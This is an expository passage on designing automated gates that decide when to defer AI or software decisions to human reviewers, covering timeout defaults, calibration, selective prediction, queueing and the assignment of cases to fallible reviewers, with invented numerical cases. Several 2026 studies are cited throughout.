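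H isn't constant either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the reviewer in the invented case wrongly rejected good submissions as often as the radiologists wrongly flagged healthy cases, the expected loss from deferring with q = 0.6 and acceptance as the default would be 4.9 in the early morning. It would rise to 5.98 by late morning, almost the same as accepting without asking anyone.

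Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks changes in an expert's accuracy using the time of day and the expert's recent record. On a picture-sorting task, it was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. The experts were simulations based on real people's accuracy curves. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed those people's actual answers, although the sample for one of the three people was too small to be sure.

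The value of q depends partly on how much the gate defers, because each deferred case lengthens the queue for the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by deferring a case only if the expected loss from an automatic error exceeds the review fee plus the penalty for the extra waiting the case causes. The model applies the same penalty for every round a case waits. This suits a customer-service queue better than a funding call, where almost all the harm from waiting occurs at once, when the deadline passes.

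Saketos and colleagues also point out that deferral provides feedback, a benefit the formula leaves out. In their model, only an expert's review shows whether the system's answer was right. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some type of case early on, it stops deferring those cases and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest plausible estimate of its accuracy until reviews support a higher one, which makes it defer more at first.

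Operators should do this arithmetic in ordinary code, because a language model may not follow the rule even when told to. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) gave four decision models a rule for choosing between a fast option and deferral to a slower, better one. The researchers changed the weight on cost so that the right choice switched. None of the models got both versions of any request right, and two chose the fast option every time. When the researchers calculated the value of each option and put it in the prompt, two of the four got both versions of every request right.

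### What should happen if nobody answers?

Engineers who build approval steps for AI agents usually choose to block an action if no reviewer responds in time. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services tells developers to set a safe fallback for this case, "typically blocking the operation". *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling agents, treats a request that times out as rejected. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows an expired hold to end in denial, escalation or an unresolved state, but never in execution.

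This is good advice for the actions it was meant for, such as deleting data or moving money. Suppose an agent asks to delete some customer records. If the request is legitimate, blocking it causes a loss of only 1, because someone can run the deletion tomorrow. If it is a mistake, allowing it causes a loss of 400. Even if the chance of a mistake is only 1%, the expected loss is 4 from allowing the deletion and about 1 from blocking it.

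Blocking on timeout is a bad choice when the request can't be repeated tomorrow and a wrongful acceptance does limited harm. Suppose that, in the last hour of the invented case, the gate would otherwise have accepted the submission. If it instead asks for a review with q = 0.6 and blocks on timeout, the expected loss rises from 6 to 8.2, and the added human oversight makes applicants more likely to lose their chance.

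If nobody has answered by the deadline, the gate should still apply the threshold formula, rejecting when p is above the threshold (0.80 here) and accepting otherwise. It should not accept everything on timeout, because some submissions are bad enough to reject even in the last hour.

In the urgent house purchase, the transfer is 60% likely to be fraudulent and either error would mean a loss of 40, so the system should block it by default. Asking a reviewer is still worthwhile if the chance of an answer in time is above about 4%, because an answer from a reviewer who errs 10% of the time would cut the expected loss from 16 to 4.

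The gate should choose the default based on how bad each error would be when time runs out. A case deferred a month early may still be in the queue an hour before the deadline, by which time R has risen from 1 to 40. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* has a similar safeguard, in which the software repeats every check against current conditions when it returns to a held request, instead of resuming the old decision.

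*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, requires operators to choose in advance what happens when a reviewer does not respond in time. The system may ask the next reviewer, suspend the case, end the session or approve automatically. It may not approve automatically if the operator has classed the action as high-value, and once every reviewer on the list has timed out, it can only suspend the case or end the session.

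Asking several reviewers in turn can greatly improve the chance of getting an answer in time. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of answering within 20 minutes, asking them one after another during the last hour raises q from 0.4 to 0.78, just above the 0.76 required for deferral when the default is rejection. But if none of them answers about the law firm's caller on day 80, and the case stays suspended until day 91, the caller is no better off than after a refusal.

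Sato's ban has a sound purpose, since nobody should get a large payment approved just because no reviewer was available. But "high-value" may also describe the submissions whose rejection would do the most harm. An operator can avoid this problem and still decide in advance by declaring a rule based on p and the two costs instead of one outcome for every case.

A common rule for when agents should ask for help needs a similar change. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action would exceed a spending limit. A gate could use this rule if its list of irreversible actions included both rejecting someone shortly before a deadline and leaving someone without an answer until the deadline has passed.

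### The CASEL simulation

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system does better when it chooses its checks by how much harm a mistake would do. The software, also called CASEL, sits between an AI agent and its tools. For each proposed action, it estimates the probability of failure, the harm if the action fails (from 0 to 1) and how reversible the action is. It then picks the option with the lowest combined total of expected remaining harm, computation and burden on people.

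In the main test, it had four options: execute the action directly, verify it automatically, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person for approval. Sandboxes were available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with high estimated harm.

The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with different random seeds. Each run had 6,000 tasks of 20 actions, for a total of 120,000 actions, plus another 40,000 actions for calibrating the failure estimates. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A task counted as harmful if at least one action with a harm of 0.45 or more failed. All the methods in the table used the same amount of computation, except the agent with no checks.

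| Method | Harmful tasks | Actions needing human approval | Tasks with no failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0% | 29.48% |
| Rank by probability of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% | 48.79% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% | 47.01% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% | 46.56% |
| Rank by probability × harm | 5.82% | 12.6% | 46.26% |
| Rank by harm alone | 4.38% | 13.8% | 43.54% |

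CASEL cut harmful tasks by more than half compared with a gate that had the same options but used them on the actions most likely to fail. Slightly more tasks went wrong in some way with CASEL, because it devoted less effort to errors that hardly mattered.

The simpler gate, which multiplied probability by harm, did even better on harmful tasks, at 5.82%, but it sent 45% more actions to people. An operator with plenty of reviewers could reasonably prefer it, since CASEL's more elaborate calculation helps mainly when reviewers' time is scarce.

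Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CASEL's gain to matching the check to how reversible the action is, because the share of harmful tasks rose to 15.53% without that step. But the version without it could only verify, and lacked the two strongest checks, the sandbox and human approval, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing what is reversible from that of having better checks. The gate that ranked by probability of failure also matched its checks to reversibility, and 14.75% of its tasks were still harmful.

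The researchers also tried giving each task a total risk budget. With the same amount of computing, this raised the share of harmful tasks to 11.82%, because once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

These results depend on how well the checks work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They assumed that automatic verification leaves 42% of failures in place, the sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of harmful tasks rose to 21.0% under CASEL, compared with 24.3% under the gate that ranked by probability of failure. CASEL still did better, but the size of its benefit in a real system is unknown.

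The simulated approver also always answers. If 40% of the requests timed out and the software then went ahead with the action, human approval would leave about 42% of failures in place, the same as automatic verification, which uses less than half as much computation. If the software blocked those actions instead, fewer than 3% of failures would remain, but it would also block 40% of the legitimate actions sent for approval. The simulation does not measure the harm from blocking them.

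## Can the system tell which of its decisions are doubtful?

The rules for rejecting and for deferring both use p, the gate's estimate of how likely a submission is to be bad. If p is wrong, the gate may reject a good applicant without asking a reviewer, because the case looks clear. The estimates must rank cases correctly, so that the most doubtful ones reach a reviewer first. The probabilities must also be accurate, because the threshold formula compares them with a ratio of costs. Some systems rank cases well but produce inaccurate probabilities.

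### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model scores its confidence in each decision, keeps the decisions that score above a cut-off set by the operator, and abstains on the other cases. Coverage is the share of cases it decides. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate on the decided cases. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage.

An operator can fix the coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides itself, and make as few errors as possible on those cases, instead of setting a maximum error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this bounded abstention. A funder whose reviewers can read only 400 of 1,000 applications has to do this, because the system must decide the other 600.

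Suppose a gate handles 1,000 submissions and rejects those it rates as more likely bad than good. The table shows the gate's mistakes at four levels of coverage. The last two columns use the losses from the invented case, which are 10 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection a month early, and 40 for a false rejection in the last hour.

| Coverage | False rejections | False acceptances | Error rate | Loss per decided case, a month early | Loss per decided case, last hour |
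|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 100 | 12% | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| 80% | 11 | 45 | 7% | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 8 | 16 | 4% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.65 |

When the system decides only 40% of cases instead of all of them, its error rate falls to a sixth of what it was. The loss per decided case falls by 94% a month early but by only 64% in the last hour, because most of the remaining mistakes are false rejections made with high confidence.

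Ranking cases by expected loss instead of confidence also helps here. In the CASEL simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it almost halved the average harm from actions that went ahead unchecked.

### Calibration and how to repair it

A gate is calibrated if about 70% of the submissions it rates 70% likely to be bad turn out to be bad, and likewise for every other percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain the usual measures. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. A gate can score close to zero on this measure by giving every decision the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but this is useless for choosing what to review. The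 Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

A study of mathematical research shows that a model's stated probabilities can be far too high and still help rank which problems it is more likely to solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. On the 87 that proved to be clear and still open, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the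 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Yet its probabilities ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

It is much harder to predict whether an open conjecture will be resolved than whether an application meets a funder's criteria, so a gate's error may be far smaller. Still, scores like these would be good enough to decide which cases reviewers should read first, but it would be useless to compare them with a threshold of 0.80.

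Operators can repair calibration without retraining the model. They take past cases that the model did not see in training and replace each score with the share of cases at that score that turned out bad. If 70% of submissions scored at 0.95 were bad, 0.95 becomes 0.70. Isotonic regression maps old scores to new ones with a curve that never falls as the score rises. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities, which makes overconfident probabilities less extreme.

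In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, isotonic regression cut expected calibration error by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. The method corrects the confidence scores but doesn't rank cases any better, so it hardly changes the risk-coverage curve. It also requires outcomes for rejected submissions, which a funder won't have unless people assess a sample of them.

### How overconfidence breaks the threshold

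In the last hour of the invented case, the gate should reject anything more than 80% likely to be bad. Suppose it gives each of 100 submissions a 95% chance of being bad, but only 70 of them are. By the gate's estimate, rejecting them all has an expected loss of 5 × 40 = 200, and accepting them all has an expected loss of 95 × 10 = 950. The actual loss is 30 × 40 = 1,200 for rejecting them and 70 × 10 = 700 for accepting them, so the gate makes the more harmful choice.

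Overconfidence can also stop a gate from deferring to a human when its automatic choice is right. In an audit of AI agents that answer questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence was about 98%, and about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

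If a gate had the same gap as GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of the submissions it rated 98% likely to be bad would actually be bad. Rejecting them would still be slightly better than accepting them. But the gate would calculate an expected loss of 0.8 for rejecting one and about 1.6 for asking a reviewer who is certain to answer in time and errs 10% of the time, so it would reject without asking. The true expected losses are 7.2 for rejecting and about 2.0 for asking.

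### What the statistical guarantees promise

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to set a confidence cut-off with a guaranteed error rate, for operators who want more than a good record on past cases. The operator sorts a sample of labelled cases by confidence and tries a series of cut-offs. For each cut-off, the method counts the errors among the cases above it and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It then looks for the cut-off that covers the most cases while keeping this rate within the operator's limit.

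The method is designed to keep the true error rate on the decided cases within the limit, with a probability the operator chooses, such as 99.9%. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on an image classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. With an error limit of 1%, the classifier decided 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average loss instead. With n labelled cases and a largest possible loss of B, the operator picks the least cautious setting for which

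(total loss on the sample + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. Suppose a funder has 999 labelled applications and wants the gate to wrongly reject no more than 2% of all applications. Each false rejection counts as 1, so the funder picks the lowest rejection threshold that produces at most 19 of them in the sample.

This method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α, averaged over both the samples the operator might have drawn and the possible next cases. An operator with an unlucky sample may therefore run a gate that exceeds the limit. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, this one does not bound the probability of that happening.

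The original version of conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. False rejections meet this condition, since a higher rejection threshold can only remove them. The error rate on decided cases may not meet it, because a higher confidence cut-off may discard more right decisions than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to that case by adding a correction for how much the result depends on any single labelled case. In a test with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. It raised the classifier's accuracy from just below the target to just above it.

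Both methods assume that future cases resemble the sample. A funder that labels applications from the first three weeks of a call has no guarantee about those from the last hour. Even with a representative sample, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applications arrive in the last hour, and the gate wrongly rejects 8 of those 20 and 12 of the other 980. The overall rate is 2%, which is within the gate's limit, but the rate for last-hour applications is 40%. With the invented losses, the 12 early mistakes do 12 units of harm and the 8 last-hour mistakes do 320.

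The funder can improve on this by limiting average harm instead of the number of mistakes. With a limit of 0.1 units per application and a largest loss of 40, a sample of 999 can contain at most 60 units of harm, such as one late false rejection and 20 early ones. This rules out the pattern above, though the limit still applies to an average over everyone.

A separate guarantee for late applicants requires labelled late cases. Even for a single cut-off chosen in advance, the funder would need 688 late cases without a mistake to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. At 20 late cases per funding call, collecting them would take 35 calls. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence would require only 29 late cases without a mistake, which the funder could collect in two calls.

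### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A good average can hide poor results for some groups, such as late applicants. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets of images and text in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. For instance, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

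Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the least accurate groups much less. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, deciding only the most confident half of cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model was more often wrong in that group when it was more confident.

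A system that screens grant proposals could fail in the same way if it learned that good proposals usually come from well-known laboratories. It would confidently reject a strong proposal from an unknown laboratory, so a policy of deferring low-confidence cases to a reviewer would not catch the mistake.

Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem with a training method that focuses on the error in the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. But the method requires each training example to be labeled by group, and an operator may not have thought of the group that matters.

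Angelopoulos later tried adjusting scores after training, using COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The method used 1,000 cases to adjust the scores so that the average prediction was about right for three racial groups and both sexes at once. Everyone of the same race and sex gets the same adjustment, so the method can't correct how people are ranked within such a group. Its guarantee is also weaker for rarer groups. Other things being equal, the margin of error for a group that makes up 2% of cases is 25 times the margin for one that makes up half. Angelopoulos removed the rare groups from the data before the test.

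### Do language models signal their own doubt?

Many gates now use a language model to judge submissions, and the simplest way to get a confidence score from one is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores by giving 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, though it was among the newest Google models in the test. An operator who switches to a cheaper model from the same company should therefore measure calibration again.

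The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warned models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. These instructions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% when it checked whether texts were faithful to their sources. They made models from before 2025 less accurate, while newer models lost little accuracy.

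Operators can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each word of its answer, but some companies don't release them. With repeated sampling, the operator instead puts the same case to the model, for example, ten times and treats eight matching answers as 80% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that this can improve the estimates but takes several times the computation. Repeated sampling measures consistency, so a model that misreads a form the same way every time will score 100%.

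Models have been worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Giving them more room to reason generally made them worse at abstaining, and they often gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when the models answered it. The models in *AbstentionBench*, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

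Training is a likely cause, because it usually gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount in between for abstaining. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model sometimes ended up always abstaining. A model that almost never attempts an answer has almost no successes to learn from, so the researchers changed the training objective to keep pushing it to answer correctly.

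On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small Qwen3 model trained this way gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% when told to be careful, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The careful setting corresponded to a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, which makes an answer worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. But the published rates imply that at most two-thirds of the answers it gave in that setting were right, so it remained overconfident on these hard problems. The caution carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, the model scored 0.677 on a combined measure of abstaining and answering when it should, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size.

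An operator can't look up a model's calibration in its documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked recent public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Even if companies published such results, those based on general questions might not apply to one funder's applications, so operators would still need to test the model on their own cases.

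### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the rule

Suppose a grant is open to researchers within five years of their doctorate. If an application omits the doctorate's date, a fact is missing, and a phone call can settle it. If the applicant finished six years ago but spent a year on parental leave, the facts are clear, but it is unclear whether the year of leave counts toward the five. If the call document doesn't mention leave, rereading the application will not help.

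A gate can detect missing facts without a confidence score. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that an AI agent should pause whenever a required input, piece of evidence or authorisation is missing, however confident the model is, and then name what is missing and ask for it. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable. A gate could use the same kind of check to tell applicants which document is missing while they can still send it.

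Doubt about a rule is harder to measure, because calibration requires a right answer to compare with. Hsiao's tests included summaries rated by experts, who largely agreed on whether a summary was faithful to its source (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but agreed much less on whether it picked out what was important (0.40). The models' judgements also matched the experts' ratings less well where the experts disagreed more. Hsiao's instructions made the confidence scores less sensitive to this disagreement, but they can't provide a right answer where the experts don't agree on one.

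Sampling a model's decision repeatedly can make a doubtful decision look certain. A model that applies the five-year rule literally may reject the parent ten times out of ten, even though the funder never chose that interpretation.

A model can predict how the funder would rule when there are enough past decisions to learn from. On a new question, the funder has not yet decided what its rule means, and even an accurate prediction that it would probably exclude the applicant does not give the applicant a reason for the rejection. The gate should refer the question to someone with the authority to answer it. One answer about parental leave would settle every application that raises the same point, so it is worth asking even when reviewers don't have time to read each application.

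## What if reviewers are too few, too slow or wrong?

The deferral formula uses the chance that a reviewer answers in time (q) and how often that reviewer errs. Both tend to get worse shortly before a deadline, when many people submit at once to the same few reviewers.

### A queue before a deadline

Many operators ration reviewers' time with a fixed band. The gate accepts submissions below one probability, rejects those above another and sends everything in between to a person. Lykouris and Weng (*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, 2024) describe this as existing practice on online platforms, but object that the band stays the same no matter how many cases are already waiting.

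Suppose a funder's reviewers can read 10 cases an hour between them, and one submission in five falls inside the band. On an ordinary day 40 submissions arrive each hour, so 8 go to the reviewers, who can keep up. To estimate how long each case waits, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, m is the average time per review, and c² measures how much review times vary (0 if they are all the same). With ρ at 0.8, m at 6 minutes and c² at 1, the average wait is 24 minutes. If the gate defers 9.5 cases an hour instead of 8, the wait rises to nearly two hours, though the workload grows by less than a fifth.

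Now suppose that 200 submissions arrive in each of the last five hours. The band sends 40 an hour to reviewers who can read 10, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. By the deadline, the gate has deferred 200 cases and the reviewers have read 50. If they work in order of arrival, they reach only cases from the first 75 minutes. The other 150 get the timeout default. If that default is rejection, the gate rejects 150 people whose cases it deferred because they were too uncertain to decide automatically.

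The band should narrow as the queue grows, because each review uses time that another applicant needed. With the invented losses for the last hour, and a reviewer who errs 10% of the time and is certain to answer, a review is worthwhile for any p between about 35% and 96% if no one else is waiting. If the same time could go to another review that would save 3 units of loss, the gate should defer only cases with p between about 58% and 88%. If that other review would save 5 units, the band shrinks to between 73% and 82%. It narrows toward 80%, the rejection threshold, because the better automatic decision has its highest expected loss there.

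### Lykouris and Weng's admission rule

Lykouris and Weng built a model of content moderation around this trade-off. They cite figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

In the model, software keeps or removes each post as soon as it arrives, and may also put it in a queue for human review. Every post has a limited lifetime, after which nobody views it. Until a reviewer gets to it, a wrong decision does harm in every period of that lifetime. Without a review, the expected loss is the loss per period from the better automatic decision, r, multiplied by the lifetime, ℓ. The software admits a post to the queue only if

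β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, which stands for the delay that one more post would impose on the others. The constant β sets the exchange rate between the two.

For example, suppose posts come in two types, with lifetimes of 100 and 10 periods, and r is 0.3 for both. Lykouris and Weng's formula for β gives about 0.07. The software then admits a long-lived post if no more than two of its type are waiting, and a short-lived one only if none are. When a reviewer becomes free, the software sends the oldest post of the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle each type.

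Lykouris and Weng measure the rule by its regret, meaning its average extra loss compared with an idealised planner who has the same number of reviewers but never keeps a post waiting. If software decides everything, or if people review everything, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime. A fixed band does no better in the worst case, because every post may fall outside it. Under the new rule, regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so posts that last 100 times as long raise the limit tenfold. They also prove that in some settings no policy in a broad class can do better.

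In a simulation, staffing fell from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. The rule's loss stayed close to the planner's, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

The rule needs an addition when the software must learn from reviewers' decisions. In one of the paper's examples, 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts fill the queue and no reviewer ever sees a video. With no data on videos, the software keeps them all. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a type of post the software has too little data on. A funder could do the same for an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

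Lykouris and Weng's model assumes that harm builds up evenly over a post's life, so a late review still does some good. In a funding call, a review that finishes after the deadline does none, so the rule would have to include the chance of finishing in time. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, and Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open problem.

Saketos and colleagues share that second assumption, but judge their algorithm against the best policy that faces the same queue, which is a fairer standard. They also used medical exam questions to compare it with an algorithm that ignored the queue. Taking account of the queue brought no benefit when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but the algorithm that ignored it did much worse when experts were slower.

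### Matching cases to fallible reviewers

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues drop the assumption that reviewers are perfect. Most of these researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their system, DeCCaF, distributes fraud alerts among analysts who make different mistakes and can each handle a limited number of cases.

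It has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A "human expertise model" estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about that application. It learns from past cases that each had only one analyst's decision, whereas earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case. An assigner then takes a batch of alerts, such as a day's work, and searches for the allocation expected to produce the most correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit. During training, the first two parts give more weight to costly errors, so the allocation reflects costs as well as accuracy.

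Assignments should take the whole batch into account because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana is 95% likely to be right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while Ben is 90% likely to be right on case 1 and 60% on case 2, and each has time for one case. If Ana takes case 1 and Ben takes case 2, the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If they swap cases, it is 1.80.

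Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications that another program had generated from real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them among nine synthetic analysts and a classifier. Across six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The published costs suggest that this reduction is relative to a rival method of learning to defer. They imply a reduction of about 13% compared with random assignment and 25% compared with letting the classifier decide every alert.

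DeCCaF was significantly better than the competing method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where the cost ratio penalized false rejections least and the alert rate was lower, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the human expertise model ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance.

Every scenario penalized a false rejection between about 1% and 29% as much as a false acceptance. In the last hour of the invented case, the penalty for a false rejection is four times that for a false acceptance, so the test doesn't show how DeCCaF would perform there. DeCCaF also had to give the classifier about a tenth of the alerts, even if giving it more would have been better. The experiment therefore tests how well the system allocates reviews but doesn't show how many cases it should defer.

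The synthetic analysts are a bigger limitation. Each is a formula that takes the right answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application and the alert model's score. Alves and colleagues built them to do better, on average, than rejecting every alert. They don't get tired, rush when the queue is long, or stop reading because the software is usually right. The experiment shows that if analysts' errors follow a stable pattern, software can learn some of it and use it. Testing whether the pattern stays stable once the software chooses the analysts' cases would require real analysts.

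Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager may mistake this for poor work. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

### Which case should a reviewer read first?

DeCCaF decides who reviews each case but ignores the order of reviews within a batch, which can matter as much as the number of reviewers. Suppose it is 4pm, one reviewer is on duty until 5pm, and five cases are waiting. The table lists them in order of arrival. The fourth column gives the expected loss that a review before the deadline would avoid. The last column gives that loss per minute of review time, counting only losses that become irreversible today.

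| Case | Deadline | Review time | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday | 30 minutes | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4.30pm today | 30 minutes | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5pm today | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.20 |
| D | 5pm today | 20 minutes | 8 | 0.40 |
| E | 5pm today | 10 minutes | 5 | 0.50 |

If the reviewer reads in order of arrival, A takes until 4.30pm, when B lapses, and C takes the rest of the hour. B, D and E go unread, for a loss of 16. If the reviewer goes by earliest deadline, they read B and then C, which arrived before D and E, and the loss is 13. If the reviewer goes by loss avoided per minute, they read E, D and C. The loss is then 3, from B alone, because A can wait until tomorrow.

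Reviewing the case with the earliest deadline first works well when there is enough time, because if one reviewer can meet every deadline in some order, they can also do it in this one. But in a surge, when the reviewer can't finish every case in time, they spend their time on whichever case is about to expire, even if little depends on it.

Ranking by loss per minute is better in a surge but can also go wrong. With 30 minutes left, it would put a 10-minute case worth 5 ahead of a 30-minute case worth 9, leaving no time for the larger one. Software can avoid this by comparing whole schedules. A harder problem is that the ranking relies on the gate's own estimates, so an applicant who is misjudged with high confidence goes to the bottom. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) derives a near-optimal ranking for busy queues that allows for a model's errors in classifying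 jobs. Even so, an operator should reserve some reviews for randomly chosen cases.

Some applicants will also object that the order is unfair. First come, first served is easy to understand and check, while ranking by loss per minute favours people with simple cases over people whose circumstances take half an hour to read. The objection is reasonable when the losses are similar, but weak when one applicant can wait until Friday and another can't.

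### Urgent and standard tiers in US health insurance

Ranking every case requires an estimate of every loss. A cruder method is to sort cases into tiers with different time limits, as the US does for prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), the federal agency for public health insurance, requires insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. From January 2026, these limits apply to private Medicare plans and to public programmes for people on low incomes and for children, but not to drugs or to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplaces.

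The insurer must answer sooner if the patient's condition requires it, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. It can also get an extension on a standard request, to 14 days in total. Many of these plans previously had 14 days for any standard request. In April 2026 CMS proposed shorter limits for drugs as well.

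Tiers have practical advantages over a continuous ranking. A patient knows when to expect an answer, and a regulator can check dates without having to judge how much harm a delay did. But the results depend heavily on who decides which requests are urgent, and a request that becomes urgent on day three needs a way to move up. Two tiers also don't set an order within each, so a hospital patient who needs an answer in six hours has no priority over one in the same tier who can wait three days.

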